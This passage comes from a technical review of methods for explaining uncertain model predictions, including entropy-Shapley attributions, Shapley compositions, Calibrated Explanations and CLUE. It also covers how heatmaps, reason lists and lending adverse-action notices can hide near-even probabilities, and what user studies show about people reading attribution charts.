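*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) extends the average-entropy game to models that predict several things together, such as the temperature at each hour of the day. Suppose a model gives Saturday and Sunday each a 50% chance of rain. If the days are independent, there are four equally likely weekends and the joint entropy is 2 bits. If a slow weather system makes both days wet or both dry, the joint entropy is 1 bit, even though each day on its own is just as uncertain.

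Koenen and colleagues attribute entropy at three levels. If the weather system is the only feature and the reference case has independent days, its attributions are as follows:

- The marginal game treats each day separately and gives the feature zero.
- The sequential game measures the uncertainty left in each day once the earlier days are known. It gives the feature 0 for Saturday and −1 bit for Sunday.
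- The joint game measures the uncertainty of the whole weekend and gives it −1 bit.

The sequential attributions always sum to the joint attribution. Subtracting the joint attribution from the sum of the marginal attributions gives the feature's effect on the dependence between outputs, which is +1 bit here.

In a synthetic forecast with four outputs, the method correctly identified the role the researchers had given each feature, including one that affected only the correlation. In a forecast of bicycle rentals, the 6 a.m. temperature on a weekend day lowered the total uncertainty of the day's forecast and strengthened the dependence between time blocks. For two electricity forecasters of similar accuracy, the dependence between hours accounted for a much larger share of the attributions in Chronos than in DeepAR, although two ways of estimating Chronos's share gave quite different figures.

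These are forecasts of quantities. For the normal distributions in the first two tests, a feature that changes only the average gets no entropy attribution. The games also combine aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty unless the model separates them. For a classifier with several near-even outputs, such as two related diagnoses, the games could show whether the uncertainties are linked, but they do not make a single near-even output easier to explain.

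### Two features that cancel

A two-feature model shows what entropy attributions can miss. The baseline log-odds are 0, one feature adds 2 and the other subtracts 2.

| Known features | Log-odds | Probability | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The +2 feature | +2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| The −2 feature | −2 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Whichever feature is added first lowers the entropy by 0.47 bits, and the other then raises it by the same amount. Averaging the two orders equally gives each feature an attribution of zero. An input whose features carry no evidence also gets two zeros. Watson and colleagues concede that averaging over groups of features makes Shapley values harder to interpret, and here the averaging hides the conflict between the two features.

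The pairwise interaction reveals it. This is the joint effect of the two features minus their separate effects:

$$H_{12} - H_1 - H_2 + H_0 = 1 - 0.53 - 0.53 + 1 \approx 0.95 \text{ bits}.$$

The interaction is zero for the input without evidence. The interaction's sign is not a perfect test for conflict, because a pair of +2 features has a small positive interaction of 0.08 bits. Once one feature has removed most of the uncertainty, the other has little left to remove.

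The reason for the interaction is easiest to see near the boundary, where entropy is roughly quadratic in the log-odds $z$:

$$H \approx 1 - \frac{z^2}{8\ln 2}.$$

If two features contribute $a$ and $b$, then $z^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab$. The product $2ab$ belongs to neither feature alone, and it raises the entropy when the features disagree. (At log-odds of 2 the approximation exaggerates the fall in entropy, but the pattern is the same.)

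A second-order explanation, which scores pairs of features as well as single features, can therefore show uncertainty that single-feature scores miss. But 20 features have 190 pairs, and in this example the ordinary log-odds attributions are a simpler solution. They are +2 and −2 when the features conflict, and 0 and 0 when neither provides evidence. Together with the baseline, they show that the model is uncertain and why.

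### Disagreement within an ensemble

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, apply a second-order method to a different measure, the variance of the predictions of an ensemble of neural networks. Variance is also built from products. They explain every network with an ordinary attribution method and compute how the attributions vary together:

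$$R_{ij} = \operatorname{Cov}_m\!\left(\phi_i^{(m)}, \phi_j^{(m)}\right),$$

where $\phi_i^{(m)}$ is the attribution of feature $i$ in network $m$. If each network's attributions sum to its output, the entries of $R$ sum to the variance of the predictions.

This measure of doubt does not necessarily depend on how close the predicted probability is to 50%. If every network attributes +2 to one feature and −2 to another, every entry of $R$ is zero, even though they all predict 50%. If one network has +3 and −3 and another has +1 and −1, both still predict 50% and the total variance is zero. But the two entries for the pair are −1 each, and each feature has a diagonal entry of +1, which shows that the networks disagree about the evidence despite making the same prediction.

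People usually want one number per feature, so Bley and colleagues try two summaries. One keeps only the diagonal, and the other, the marginal summary, adds half of every interaction the feature is part of, which would make both scores zero in the last example. They tested the summaries by removing features in order of importance and measuring how quickly the ensemble's variance fell. They did this for the 100 most uncertain test cases in each of seven regression datasets. Lower scores are better. With layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a network's output back through its layers, the diagonal averaged 0.269 and the marginal summary 0.284. Applying the same method directly to the variance scored 0.288, and an ordinary Shapley estimate scored 0.303.

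Surprisingly, the summary with less information did better. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions are hard to assign to single features and become unreliable as the test removes more of the input. The advantage over the direct method was modest, and Shapley values performed best on one of the datasets.

Another test comes closer to showing that the method finds the cause of the doubt. The researchers trained an ensemble to classify faces as male or female, leaving out all photographs of people with glasses. They then trained it on the missing photographs and selected the 100 test photographs with glasses whose uncertainty fell most. Before the additional training, the explanations highlighted the glasses, and afterwards the glasses contributed much less. A test with hats gave a similar result. Both results concern epistemic uncertainty. When the uncertainty is aleatoric, the networks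 may all output 52%, and the method will have almost nothing to explain.

### The margin between the two leading classes

With more than two classes, a natural output to explain is the margin, the log ratio of the two highest probabilities, which in a softmax classifier is the difference between those classes' raw scores. Since Shapley values of a difference are differences of Shapley values, a feature's margin attribution is simply

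$$\phi_i^{\text{margin}} = \phi_i^{a} - \phi_i^{b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two leading classes.

Suppose a model chooses between flu, a cold and an allergy. A cough adds 1.0 to the scores of both flu and cold, a fever adds 0.8 to flu and 0.2 to cold, and a runny nose adds 0.1 to flu and 0.7 to cold. The attributions for the margin of flu over cold are 0 for the cough, +0.6 for the fever and −0.6 for the runny nose. If the baseline scores are equal, flu and cold are tied, and the explanation shows that the fever favors flu as much as the runny nose favors cold. It leaves out the cough, which helps to rule out an allergy but not to choose between flu and cold.

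The margin compares only the two most likely classes. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 give almost the same margin as 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, but the third class is a real possibility only in the second case. A margin explanation therefore needs to be shown with the class probabilities.

### The whole class distribution

Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, avoid choosing two classes in advance. They turn the class probabilities into coordinates made of log ratios. With three classes, these are

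$$\tilde p_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}, \qquad \tilde p_2 = \sqrt{\frac23}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{p_1p_2}}{p_3}.$$

A prediction is then a point on a plane, and each feature's attribution, called its Shapley composition, is an arrow. The arrows, placed end to end from the average prediction, lead to the prediction being explained. The first coordinate is the margin between classes 1 and 2 divided by $\sqrt 2$, so this explanation includes the margin attributions.

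The plot can show a near tie well. Lines from the centre separate the regions where each class is the most probable, and a prediction near the boundary ends close to one of these lines. Each arrow's length shows a feature's strength over all classes, and its direction shows which classes the feature favours. In one flower classification, the arrow for petal width was 1.27 long and the arrow for sepal length only 0.28. Strong features in conflict appear as long arrows that double back, and weak evidence appears as short arrows.

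Explaining each class separately against all the rest gives attributions that add up correctly for each class, but partway through the addition the class probabilities may not sum to 1. A single arrow plot can hold at most four classes. With ten classes, a reader must choose which comparisons to look at, or use bar charts of each feature's effect. Noé and colleagues describe their experiments as simple proofs of concept, and their algorithm assumes that the features are independent.

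*Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) calculates how likely a feature is to change the model's output from one class to another. The method treats the output as a random draw from the model's class probabilities and compares the draws with and without the feature, using the same random numbers for both. Suppose a feature raises only the score of class 1 and changes the probabilities of classes 1, 2 and 3 from 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20 to 0.50, 0.375 and 0.125. It then changes the draw from class 2 to class 1 with probability 0.225 and from class 3 to class 1 with probability 0.075. The final explanation averages such probabilities over groups of known features.

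Keeping each change separate prevents some cancellations. Take a model that outputs class 1 when exactly one of two features is present and class 0 otherwise. When both are present, each feature's ordinary Shapley value is zero, because the feature raises the output if it is added first and lowers it if it is added second. The two changes cancel, as in the entropy example. The feature's distributional value instead gives a 50% chance of changing the output from 0 to 1 and a 50% chance of changing it from 1 to 0.

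On the flower data, Franceschi and colleagues found that the two methods ranked the features differently for about 80% of the training examples. In around a third of those, the most important feature was different. The choice of method therefore has a large effect on the ranking, but these results don't show which ranking is more useful. For an image classified as an Egyptian cat, the ears and tail mattered most for changing "fox squirrel" to "cat", and parts of the face mattered most for changing "terrier" to "cat". Such contrastive explanations suit a near tie, where the rival class is known. Like Shapley compositions, they take the model's probabilities as given and cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

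### Calibrated Explanations

The methods above also explain the model's probabilities without correcting any miscalibration. Calibrated Explanations, a method by Löfström and colleagues, corrects the probability first. According to *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024), an explanation contains a calibrated probability with an interval, along with a set of rules. Each rule states a condition the input meets, such as "income above £60,000", and gives that feature a weight with its own interval.

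The calibration uses a technique called Venn-Abers, which *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) sets out. It starts with the model's scores on a set of cases whose true classes are known. It adds the new case, pretends that it belongs to class 0, and fits a rising step function from scores to probabilities. It then repeats the fit with the new case in class 1. The results, $p_0$ and $p_1$, are the ends of the interval, and a common way to combine them into one estimate is

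$$\hat p = \frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}.$$

The intervals 0.50 to 0.54 and 0.30 to 0.76 both give an estimate of 0.52. The narrow interval indicates good evidence that the classes are almost evenly mixed at this score, whereas the wide one indicates too few comparable cases to tell. *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (2023) also treats the width as a sign of how certain the probability estimate is.

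*Classifier Calibration at Scale* describes the interval as guaranteed to contain the true probability if the cases are independent draws from the same distribution. But the guarantee is only that whichever of $p_0$ and $p_1$ was computed with the correct class is well calibrated over many cases. It does not bound the probability for one particular person. The predictive maintenance paper reports that, in one comparison, Venn-Abers and a single step function each improved calibration only slightly. These results concern the probabilities, so the feature weights need separate tests.

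Calibrated Explanations reports predictive uncertainty and explanation uncertainty separately. The predicted probability shows how evenly the classes are split, its interval shows how well the data support that probability, and the intervals on the feature weights show how far to trust the attributions. The method does not identify which features caused the uncertainty, although strong weights of opposite sign can indicate a conflict between features.

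### CLUE

*Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) explains uncertainty with a changed input instead of a set of scores. Its method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), searches for the most similar input for which the model's prediction is less uncertain. Unlike an ordinary counterfactual, the new input doesn't have to belong to a different class.

A simpler method would follow the gradient of the entropy, but in a two-class model this fails near the boundary, where it matters most. The slope of entropy with respect to the log-odds $z$ is $-z\,p(1-p)/\ln 2$, which falls to zero at the boundary. In a linear loan model, every feature's entropy gradient is about seven times as large for B, at 92%, as for A, at 52.5%. A gradient step may also produce an unrealistic input, such as a digit covered in noise.

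CLUE avoids unrealistic inputs by searching through the codes of a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress inputs into short codes and reconstruct them. It adjusts the code $u$ to minimise

$$H\big(y \mid x(u)\big) + d\big(x(u), x_0\big),$$

where $x(u)$ is the input reconstructed from the code, $x_0$ is the original and $d$ is the distance between them. The explanation is the difference between the original and the result. For applicant A, CLUE might clear the debt and missed payments, which would make approval more certain, or lower the income, which would make refusal more certain. Starting the search from several slightly different codes can turn up more than one answer.

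Antorán and colleagues use Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of a network's weights, so the uncertainty they explain can be total, aleatoric or epistemic. They recommend ordinary attributions for confident predictions and CLUE for uncertain ones. They argue that an uncertain prediction depends too much on chance factors in training, such as the random initial weights, and that its explanation therefore does too.

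CLUE was tested on artificial data so that the true uncertainty of each input was known. A generative model was trained on each of five real datasets, treated as the truth, and used to produce the data. This made it possible to check whether a changed input was really less uncertain or whether only the network's estimate had fallen. One score balanced the reduction in uncertainty (or, for epistemic uncertainty, in error) against the size of the change. Across the five datasets and two kinds of uncertainty, CLUE had the best score in four of ten comparisons, as did a method that replaces selected features. The gradient step had the best score in one, and one was a tie. CLUE did best on images of digits, the data with the most features.

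A second score was better for changes that kept the input realistic. The paper claims that CLUE was best in eight of ten comparisons, but its table shows six wins and a tie. In a small user study, participants predicted the model's uncertainty more accurately with CLUE than with the alternatives.

The autoencoder can introduce errors. When Antorán and colleagues used a weak one, compressing and reconstructing an uncertain digit was enough to make the classifier much more certain about it. CLUE then highlighted details that the autoencoder could not reproduce, whether or not they had caused the classifier's uncertainty. With more powerful autoencoders, smaller changes were enough to reach the same level of certainty.

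## What the display keeps and what it leaves out

People rarely see a complete list of attributions with its baseline. Software may rescale the numbers, shorten the list, keep only the features that support the prediction, or show the attributions as colours on an image. Each of these steps can hide the model's uncertainty, even when the attributions are correct. In the invented loan model, for example, a display that showed only the attribution for income would look the same for applicants A and B. Both get +2.0 for income from a baseline of −1.0, but A has a 52.5% probability of approval and B has 92.4%.

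### Shares of the total

One way to make attributions easier to read is to show each as a share of the total, ignoring signs. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggested this rescaling for comparing Neighbourhood SHAP with ordinary SHAP. For the loan applicants it gives:

| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Debt | Missed payments | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 6% | 18% | 15% | 52.5% |
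| B | 54% | 32% | 11% | 3% | 92.4% |
| C | 36% | 27% | 27% | 9% | 52.5% |

Income looks more decisive for A than for B, although the model's prediction for A is much less certain. Income has the same attribution in both cases, but B's other attributions are larger, so income makes up a smaller share of B's total. The shares don't show whether a feature supports or opposes approval, and most of B's other features support it while most of A's oppose it. If A's debt and missed payments had supported approval by the same amounts, A's shares would be unchanged, but the probability would be 91%.

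Keeping the signs helps if the baseline is also counted as an item. For A, 51% of the total then favours approval and 49% opposes it, while B's split is 77% to 23%. An even split always means log-odds of zero, so these shares reveal when a prediction is on the boundary. They are less informative away from the boundary. If all of B's numbers, including the baseline, were a tenth as large, the split would still be 77% to 23%, but the probability would be only 56%.

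Some charts instead stretch the longest bar to fill the space. C's income, at +0.4, then gets a bar as long as A's at +2.0, and C appears to have three strong reasons for approval and none against. Zhang and colleagues hoped that weak contributions would make people cautious in cases like C, but stretching the bars hides how weak the contributions are.

### Heatmaps rescaled image by image

Heatmaps often go through a similar process. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) describes min-max rescaling as the most common choice in its field, which uses heatmaps to find objects in photographs. Each value $F$ in the map becomes

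$$F' = \frac{F - \min F}{\max F - \min F},$$

so the lowest value in every image becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The original ranges can differ substantially between images. A photograph with only faint evidence for a class therefore gets a patch of the brightest colour, just like a photograph with strong evidence.

Opposing evidence can make the rest of the map look more supportive. If three regions have values of 0, 1 and 2, rescaling turns them into 0, 0.5 and 1. If the image also has a region at −8, the same three regions become 0.8, 0.9 and 1. *Normalization Matters* found this problem in real images, where an unusually low minimum raised the whole map until almost the entire image counted as the object.

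Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) report an extreme case in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. They modified a heatmap method called FullGrad to keep the signs of its values, and every value came out negative. The maps showed both red areas for positive evidence and blue areas for negative evidence only after rescaling, which turned the least negative areas red.

A scale shared between images avoids these problems. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which maps where a chosen concept appears in an image, sets the limits of its scale using a set of images with the concept and a set of random ones. Rescaling each image separately could look competitive on images that contained the concept, but it substantially increased the activation on images without it.

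*Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023) splits an image's anomaly score into components and draws a heatmap for each. A shared colour scale shows less detail within each component than separate scales do, but it makes colour strength comparable across the heatmaps, and the component maps visually add up to the map of the total score.

### What Grad-CAM discards

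Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used heatmap methods, removes negative values before anyone chooses a colour scale. It works on a late layer of an image classifier, which contains a stack of coarse maps $A^k$, each recording where some pattern occurs. For each map, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class's raw score over all positions. These averages, $\alpha_k^c$, serve as weights for adding up the maps:

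$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right).$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so an image with one region at +3 and another at −2.9 gets the same heatmap as an image with those regions at +3 and 0.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) uses a ReLU to remove negative values from its maps because this locates objects more accurately. Leaving out the ReLU increased the error by 15.3%. The paper interprets negative values as a sign of confusion between several classes in the image, which is a good reason to remove them when trying to find one object, but also to keep them when trying to show that the model is undecided.

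The part that the ReLU discards can be large. Eriksson and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps without the ReLU for randomly chosen bird photographs in which the model gave its second most probable class a probability above 0.1. In every photograph they show, the negative areas were much larger than the positive ones. The study they were reproducing had reported the opposite for ordinary heatmaps, and they suspect the discrepancy is partly due to a difference in how the maps were drawn.

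*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) found that some implementations called Grad-CAM also ignore negative gradients when they compute the weights. This can change whether a pattern counts for or against the class. If a pattern's gradients at four positions are +1, −1, +1 and −3, its ordinary weight is their average, −0.5, and it counts against the class. Setting the negative gradients to zero changes the weight to +0.5, so the pattern counts in favour.

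### Short lists

A display that shows only the top feature gives A and B the same explanation, income at +2.0. Showing a second feature would distinguish them, since A's next largest attribution is −0.6 for debt and B's is +1.2 for years in the job.

A list of only the supporting features is more misleading for A than for B. A's list includes income and a small contribution from years in the job, but omits the debt and missed payments that nearly cancelled them. Adding the listed contributions to the baseline gives log-odds of 1.2, or a 77% probability of approval instead of 52.5%. The same calculation for B gives 93%, which is less than one percentage point too high. This kind of list is therefore most misleading in conflict cases. C has no opposing features, so its list omits none, but without the baseline the list still doesn't show that C's support is only just enough.

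Combining the remaining features into one entry keeps the total correct. After income, that entry would be −0.9 for A and +1.5 for B. However, if two strong features cancelled each other, the combined entry could be small and would show neither of them. Separate entries for the remaining support and the remaining opposition would avoid this.

### Reasons that reverse at the boundary

Suppose A had spent less time in the job, so that this feature contributed 0 instead of +0.2. The log-odds would fall from 0.1 to −0.1 and the probability of approval from 52.5% to 47.5%, which would change the model's decision from approval to refusal.

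The full explanation would hardly change, because only one of the four attributions has moved, by 0.2. But a list of reasons that support the decision would change completely. The main reason for approval was income, at +2.0, while the reasons for refusal are debt and missed payments, at −0.6 and −0.5. Income is still by far the strongest feature, but it is left off the list because it now opposes the decision.

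Colours can reverse in the same way. If green means "supports the predicted class", income turns from green to red and debt from red to green when the prediction changes. A chart that always uses green for approval would look almost the same for both applicants.

The list of reasons for refusal also omits the baseline, which contributes −1.0 and counts against approval more than either listed feature. The applicant can't change the baseline, but leaving it out makes debt and missed payments appear to have outweighed an income attribution almost twice their combined size.

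### Adverse-action notices

American lenders produce one-sided lists like this by law. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's version of the rule, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires the reasons to include the principal ones, so a lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

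The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender must name the factors it actually scored, but need not explain how or why they counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may say "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The rule does not require the lender to list favourable factors or reveal how close the applicant came to passing.

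If the lender's cutoff is 50%, the refused version of A would receive a notice naming debt and missed payments. An applicant with the same debt and missed payments, but an average income and an average time in the job, would have only an 11% probability of approval and could receive exactly the same notice. The original A, approved at 52.5%, would receive no reasons, and the lender can communicate the approval just by handing over the money.

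These notices are meant to tell people what counted against them, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not fully describing the model. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose any credit score they used and the key factors that lowered it. A score might show an applicant that the refusal was close, but only if the applicant also knew the cutoff and the decision was based mainly on the score.

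The official interpretation covers borderline cases. Some lenders pass applications whose scores fall in a "gray band" to a person to decide. If that person refuses the application, the stated reasons must come from both the scoring system and the person's assessment. The lender still doesn't have to tell the applicant that the score was borderline.

A recent revision of the regulation left these rules in place. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises a final rule issued in April 2026, which removed liability for unintentional discriminatory effects and changed the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes. The summary mentions no change to the notices. The Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress, says the changes took effect on July 21, 2026.

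### Checking for uncertainty before explaining

Breeden (2025), in *How Understanding Forecast Uncertainty Resolves the Explainability Problem in Machine Learning Models*, argues that lenders should check whether a prediction is usable before explaining it. If its uncertainty is above a preset limit, the lender should ignore the prediction and use a simpler model, such as logistic regression. Otherwise, the lender can use the prediction and explain it with a method such as LIME. Breeden attributes unstable explanations near a boundary to poor predictions, and so sees little point in trying to repair the explanations.

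The proposal has a practical advantage, because it considers uncertainty before a list of reasons can hide it. But the evidence for it concerns other kinds of uncertainty than a near-even probability. Breeden uses two measures:

- Local linear uncertainty is the typical error of a linear model fitted to the original model's outputs around the input.
- Conformal uncertainty is the spread of the model's outputs when the input changes slightly. Despite its name, it doesn't compare predictions with known answers, as conformal prediction normally does.

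Breeden tested these measures on four artificial functions and found that each correlated very strongly with one measure of unstable explanations. For conformal uncertainty, the correlations were between 0.996 and 0.9999. This is hardly surprising, because for small random changes with standard deviation $\sigma$, the spread of the outputs is approximately

$$\text{SD} \approx \sigma\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert,$$

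and the corresponding measure of instability is an estimate of the same gradient's length, $\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$. Breeden derives this relation and treats it as theoretical support. It also means that the two measures are almost the same number up to a constant, so their correlation says little about whether an explanation would change.

Breeden also measures how often repeated local explanations agree on the most important features, which is closer to what an applicant would notice. If uncertainty made the list of reasons unstable, this agreement should fall as uncertainty rises. Its correlations with the two uncertainty measures ranged from −0.19 to 0.30, so in these tests neither uncertainty measure predicted well whether the main reasons would stay the same.

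The check might not flag applicant A either. If the loan model is linear in log-odds, both measures are the same for A and B on that scale, though conformal uncertainty would be higher for A if the lender measured it in probability. Even then, the simpler model could also return 52%, and a list of its reasons could be just as one-sided.

Breeden used artificial functions instead of lending data, arguing that the usual public datasets have too little nonlinearity for an interesting test. The functions were far more nonlinear than a typical credit model, and their features were independent, so the results may not apply to real applicants.

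A lender might prefer to refuse applicants whose predictions are too uncertain. Breeden expects that regulators may not accept uncertainty as a reason, in which case the lender would have to approve these applicants or use the simpler model. The text of the notice rule does not mention model uncertainty, but it does prohibit a related reason for refusal: a lender with enough data to decide can't cite an incomplete application.

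### Heatmaps for the predicted class only

An explanation of the predicted class can also hide uncertainty by leaving out the competing classes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example in which two heatmaps explain the same photograph of a dog. The heatmap of the evidence for a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the heatmap of the evidence for a transverse flute.

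Rudin argues that a heatmap shows which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses it. Many heatmaps highlight edges, which are in the same place whichever class is being explained. Someone who saw only the husky map might find it convincing because it highlights the dog. Rudin therefore considers it misleading to demonstrate a method using only the correct class.

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested whether six heatmap methods highlight different pixels for a network's two most probable classes. It used photographs that four networks had classified correctly and, for each photograph, compared the brightest 5% of pixels in the two classes' heatmaps. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. This is a lenient standard, since two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only about 5%.

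On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Grad-CAM passed on only one of the four networks, DenseNet. When the researchers took the heatmaps from a later layer of DenseNet, Grad-CAM and three related methods failed there too.

CASE, the paper's own method, was the only one to pass on all four networks. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the class being explained, then removes the part of the gradient that points in the same direction as their average. Covering the areas that CASE highlighted lowered the network's confidence about as much as covering those from Grad-CAM, so CASE's more distinctive maps were not obviously less faithful. However, CASE chooses the three classes from the network's mistakes on other images, so they may not include the rival class in an unusual near tie.

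Grad-CAM did better in an earlier test. *There and Back Again* (2020) compared heatmaps for the most and least probable classes and found that Grad-CAM's were negatively correlated. The two results are compatible, because a corgi is easier to tell from a spider than from another dog. Near a decision boundary, the relevant comparison is between the two leading classes.

Williamson and colleagues did not select near ties, but Eriksson and colleagues came closer by requiring the second class to have a probability above 0.1. The ordinary heatmaps for the two leading classes differed mostly in intensity, while heatmaps of the probability after softmax were almost mirror images. This is because Cai's formula subtracts the heatmaps of rival classes, so what the two leading classes share largely cancels out.

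Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted areas favoured the class they were supposed to support. They kept the areas that Grad-CAM marked as positive for the second most likely class and blurred the rest. Counting only the two leading classes, the second class's average probability rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with ordinary heatmaps, so the first class was still more probable on average. With heatmaps of the softmax probability, the second class's average rose to 0.759. The ordinary heatmaps had apparently marked many areas that supported both classes.

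### What a display needs

For a two-class additive model, you can recover the split from a few numbers. The table shows these numbers for the three applicants and for the version of A that the model refused.

| | A | A, refused | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Features for approval | +2.2 | +2.0 | +3.6 | +1.1 |
| Features against approval | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
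| Total log-odds | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability of approval | 52.5% | 47.5% | 92.4% | 52.5% |

The opposing evidence distinguishes A, whose evidence conflicts, from C, whose evidence is weak, and the baseline shows that C's support is only just enough. The total and the probability express the same number, but both are useful because the attributions add up in log-odds, which few people can convert to probabilities in their heads.

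If the display draws these numbers as bars or colours, it also needs a fixed scale, so that +2.0 looks the same for every applicant and C's small attributions look small. One side should always mean approval. With three or more classes, the display should name the second most probable class and give its probability.

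## What people conclude from ordinary attribution displays

A careful reader can recover a near-even split from a chart that shows every attribution, the baseline and a fixed scale, but people may not read it that way. Part of the case for local explanations was the hope that explanations of uncertain predictions would look inconclusive and so make people more cautious. Zhang and colleagues tested this, and knew of no earlier test on people making decisions with a model's help.

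### The income experiments

Participants guessed whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight of the person's attributes, such as age, occupation and marital status, and next to each one was the number of people in ten with that value who earned above the threshold. After 20 practice trials, each participant did 40 more, eight from each ten-point band of the model's confidence between 50% and 100%. On each trial they made their own prediction, saw information from the model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. A correct final answer earned five cents and a wrong one lost two.

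The first experiment, with 72 participants, tested the effect of showing the model's confidence, phrased as the number of times out of ten that the model is right about similar people. The researchers checked that the model was well calibrated. Participants who did not see the confidence deferred to the model at about the same rate whether it was nearly certain or nearly undecided. Those who saw it deferred much more often when the confidence was above 80%, and seemingly a little less often when it was below 60%. This difference in pattern was significant (p < .001) and appeared even among participants who had to decide whether to delegate without seeing the model's answer.

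In the second experiment, nine new participants saw a chart of SHAP values instead of the model's confidence. Orange bars showed features that pushed the prediction towards an income above $50,000, blue bars showed features that pushed it below, and an extra bar showed the baseline. Zhang and colleagues compared these participants with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen only the model's prediction and one that had also seen its confidence.

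The chart group switched to the model's answer about as often as the prediction-only group (p = .66) and less often than the confidence group (p < .001). Their switching rate also appeared to be about the same at every confidence level. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups (p = .457), though it was, if anything, slightly lower with the chart.

### How much nine participants can show

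The p = .66 result compares how often the two groups switched overall, so it doesn't show whether people learned anything about the model's confidence from the chart. If the chart had made people switch more at 95% and less at 55%, the overall rate might not have changed. The relevant test is whether switching rose more steeply with confidence in one group than in the other. Zhang and colleagues ran this test only on all three groups together. The result was significant, but the confidence group's steep rise could have produced it alone. The plots for the chart and the bare prediction look similarly flat, but that is the only evidence on how those two groups compare.

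Each group also had only nine people. At that size, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.4 standard deviations, which is huge for a change of display. The chart group did 72 trials at each confidence level, and only trials where the participant had first disagreed with the model counted towards switching. The chart group was also recruited separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to see the bars.

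The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that an attribution chart is no substitute for stating the model's confidence, but only weak evidence that the chart has no effect.

### Judging the top feature instead of adding the bars

Zhang and colleagues point out that participants could in theory have worked out the model's confidence by adding up the bars. They suspect this was not obvious to people without training in machine learning, who may have only checked whether the top features made sense.

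Two charts show attributions for low-confidence predictions. In both, marital status is the main reason to predict a high income, which is sensible and would often be the main reason in a confident prediction too. One feature therefore stands out in each chart, contrary to the original hope that none would. This is not surprising, since the attributions have to make up for a low baseline. As with loan applicants A and B, a reader who asks only whether the top feature is a good reason will be as satisfied with a near-even prediction as with a confident one.

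The null result has other possible explanations. The chart may have held too much information, some participants may have ignored it, or a different design might have worked better. The experiment can't distinguish between them because it recorded what people chose but not how they read the chart.

Checking whether the reasons make sense is still useful. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* had 501 participants pick mushrooms with the help of an image classifier. Each saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, similar example images, or concepts the network responded to. The examples improved decisions the most overall, but the effects varied from item to item. All three explanation types seemed to help most when they revealed a reason to doubt an incorrect classification.

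Readers can doubt a prediction because they notice a bad reason for it, such as the word "Host" in the post about atheism, so their doubt need not depend on the model's probability. They may object to a 99% prediction based on an irrelevant word but see nothing wrong with a 52% prediction based on income and debt.

### Five outcomes that are easy to confuse

Experiments on explanations measure several different things, and a display can improve one of them without improving the others:

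- **Estimating the probability.** Does the reader know that the model gave 52% and not 95%?
- **Agreement.** How often does the reader's final answer match the model's?
- **Switching.** When the reader's first answer differs from the model's, how often does the reader adopt the model's?
- **The reader's confidence.** How sure does the reader feel?
- **Accuracy.** Is the final answer right?

Only the first question directly tests whether an explanation conveyed the model's uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues asked something close to it in their small study of CLUE. Zhang and colleagues did not, so they had to infer what participants understood from how participants behaved.

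Agreement is the most ambiguous measure, because people can agree with a model without being influenced by it. Suppose readers already agree with the model on 90 of 100 easy cases and 60 of 100 hard ones, and switch to its answer in half of the remaining cases. They then agree with it on 95% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones. If the model is also more confident on the easy cases, readers appear to follow its confidence, although they switched at the same rate on both. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat switching as the stricter measure. Papantonis and Belle (2025) add in *Why not both?* that even switching measures reliance rather than trust, since people may adopt a model's answer just because they have no idea themselves.

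Accuracy can also mislead, particularly near the boundary. If a well-calibrated model gives 52%, someone who follows it in 100 such cases will be right about 52 times, and someone who does the opposite about 48 times. At 95%, the numbers are about 95 and 5. A reader who wrongly treats a near-even prediction as firm therefore loses almost no accuracy, unless they know something the model doesn't.

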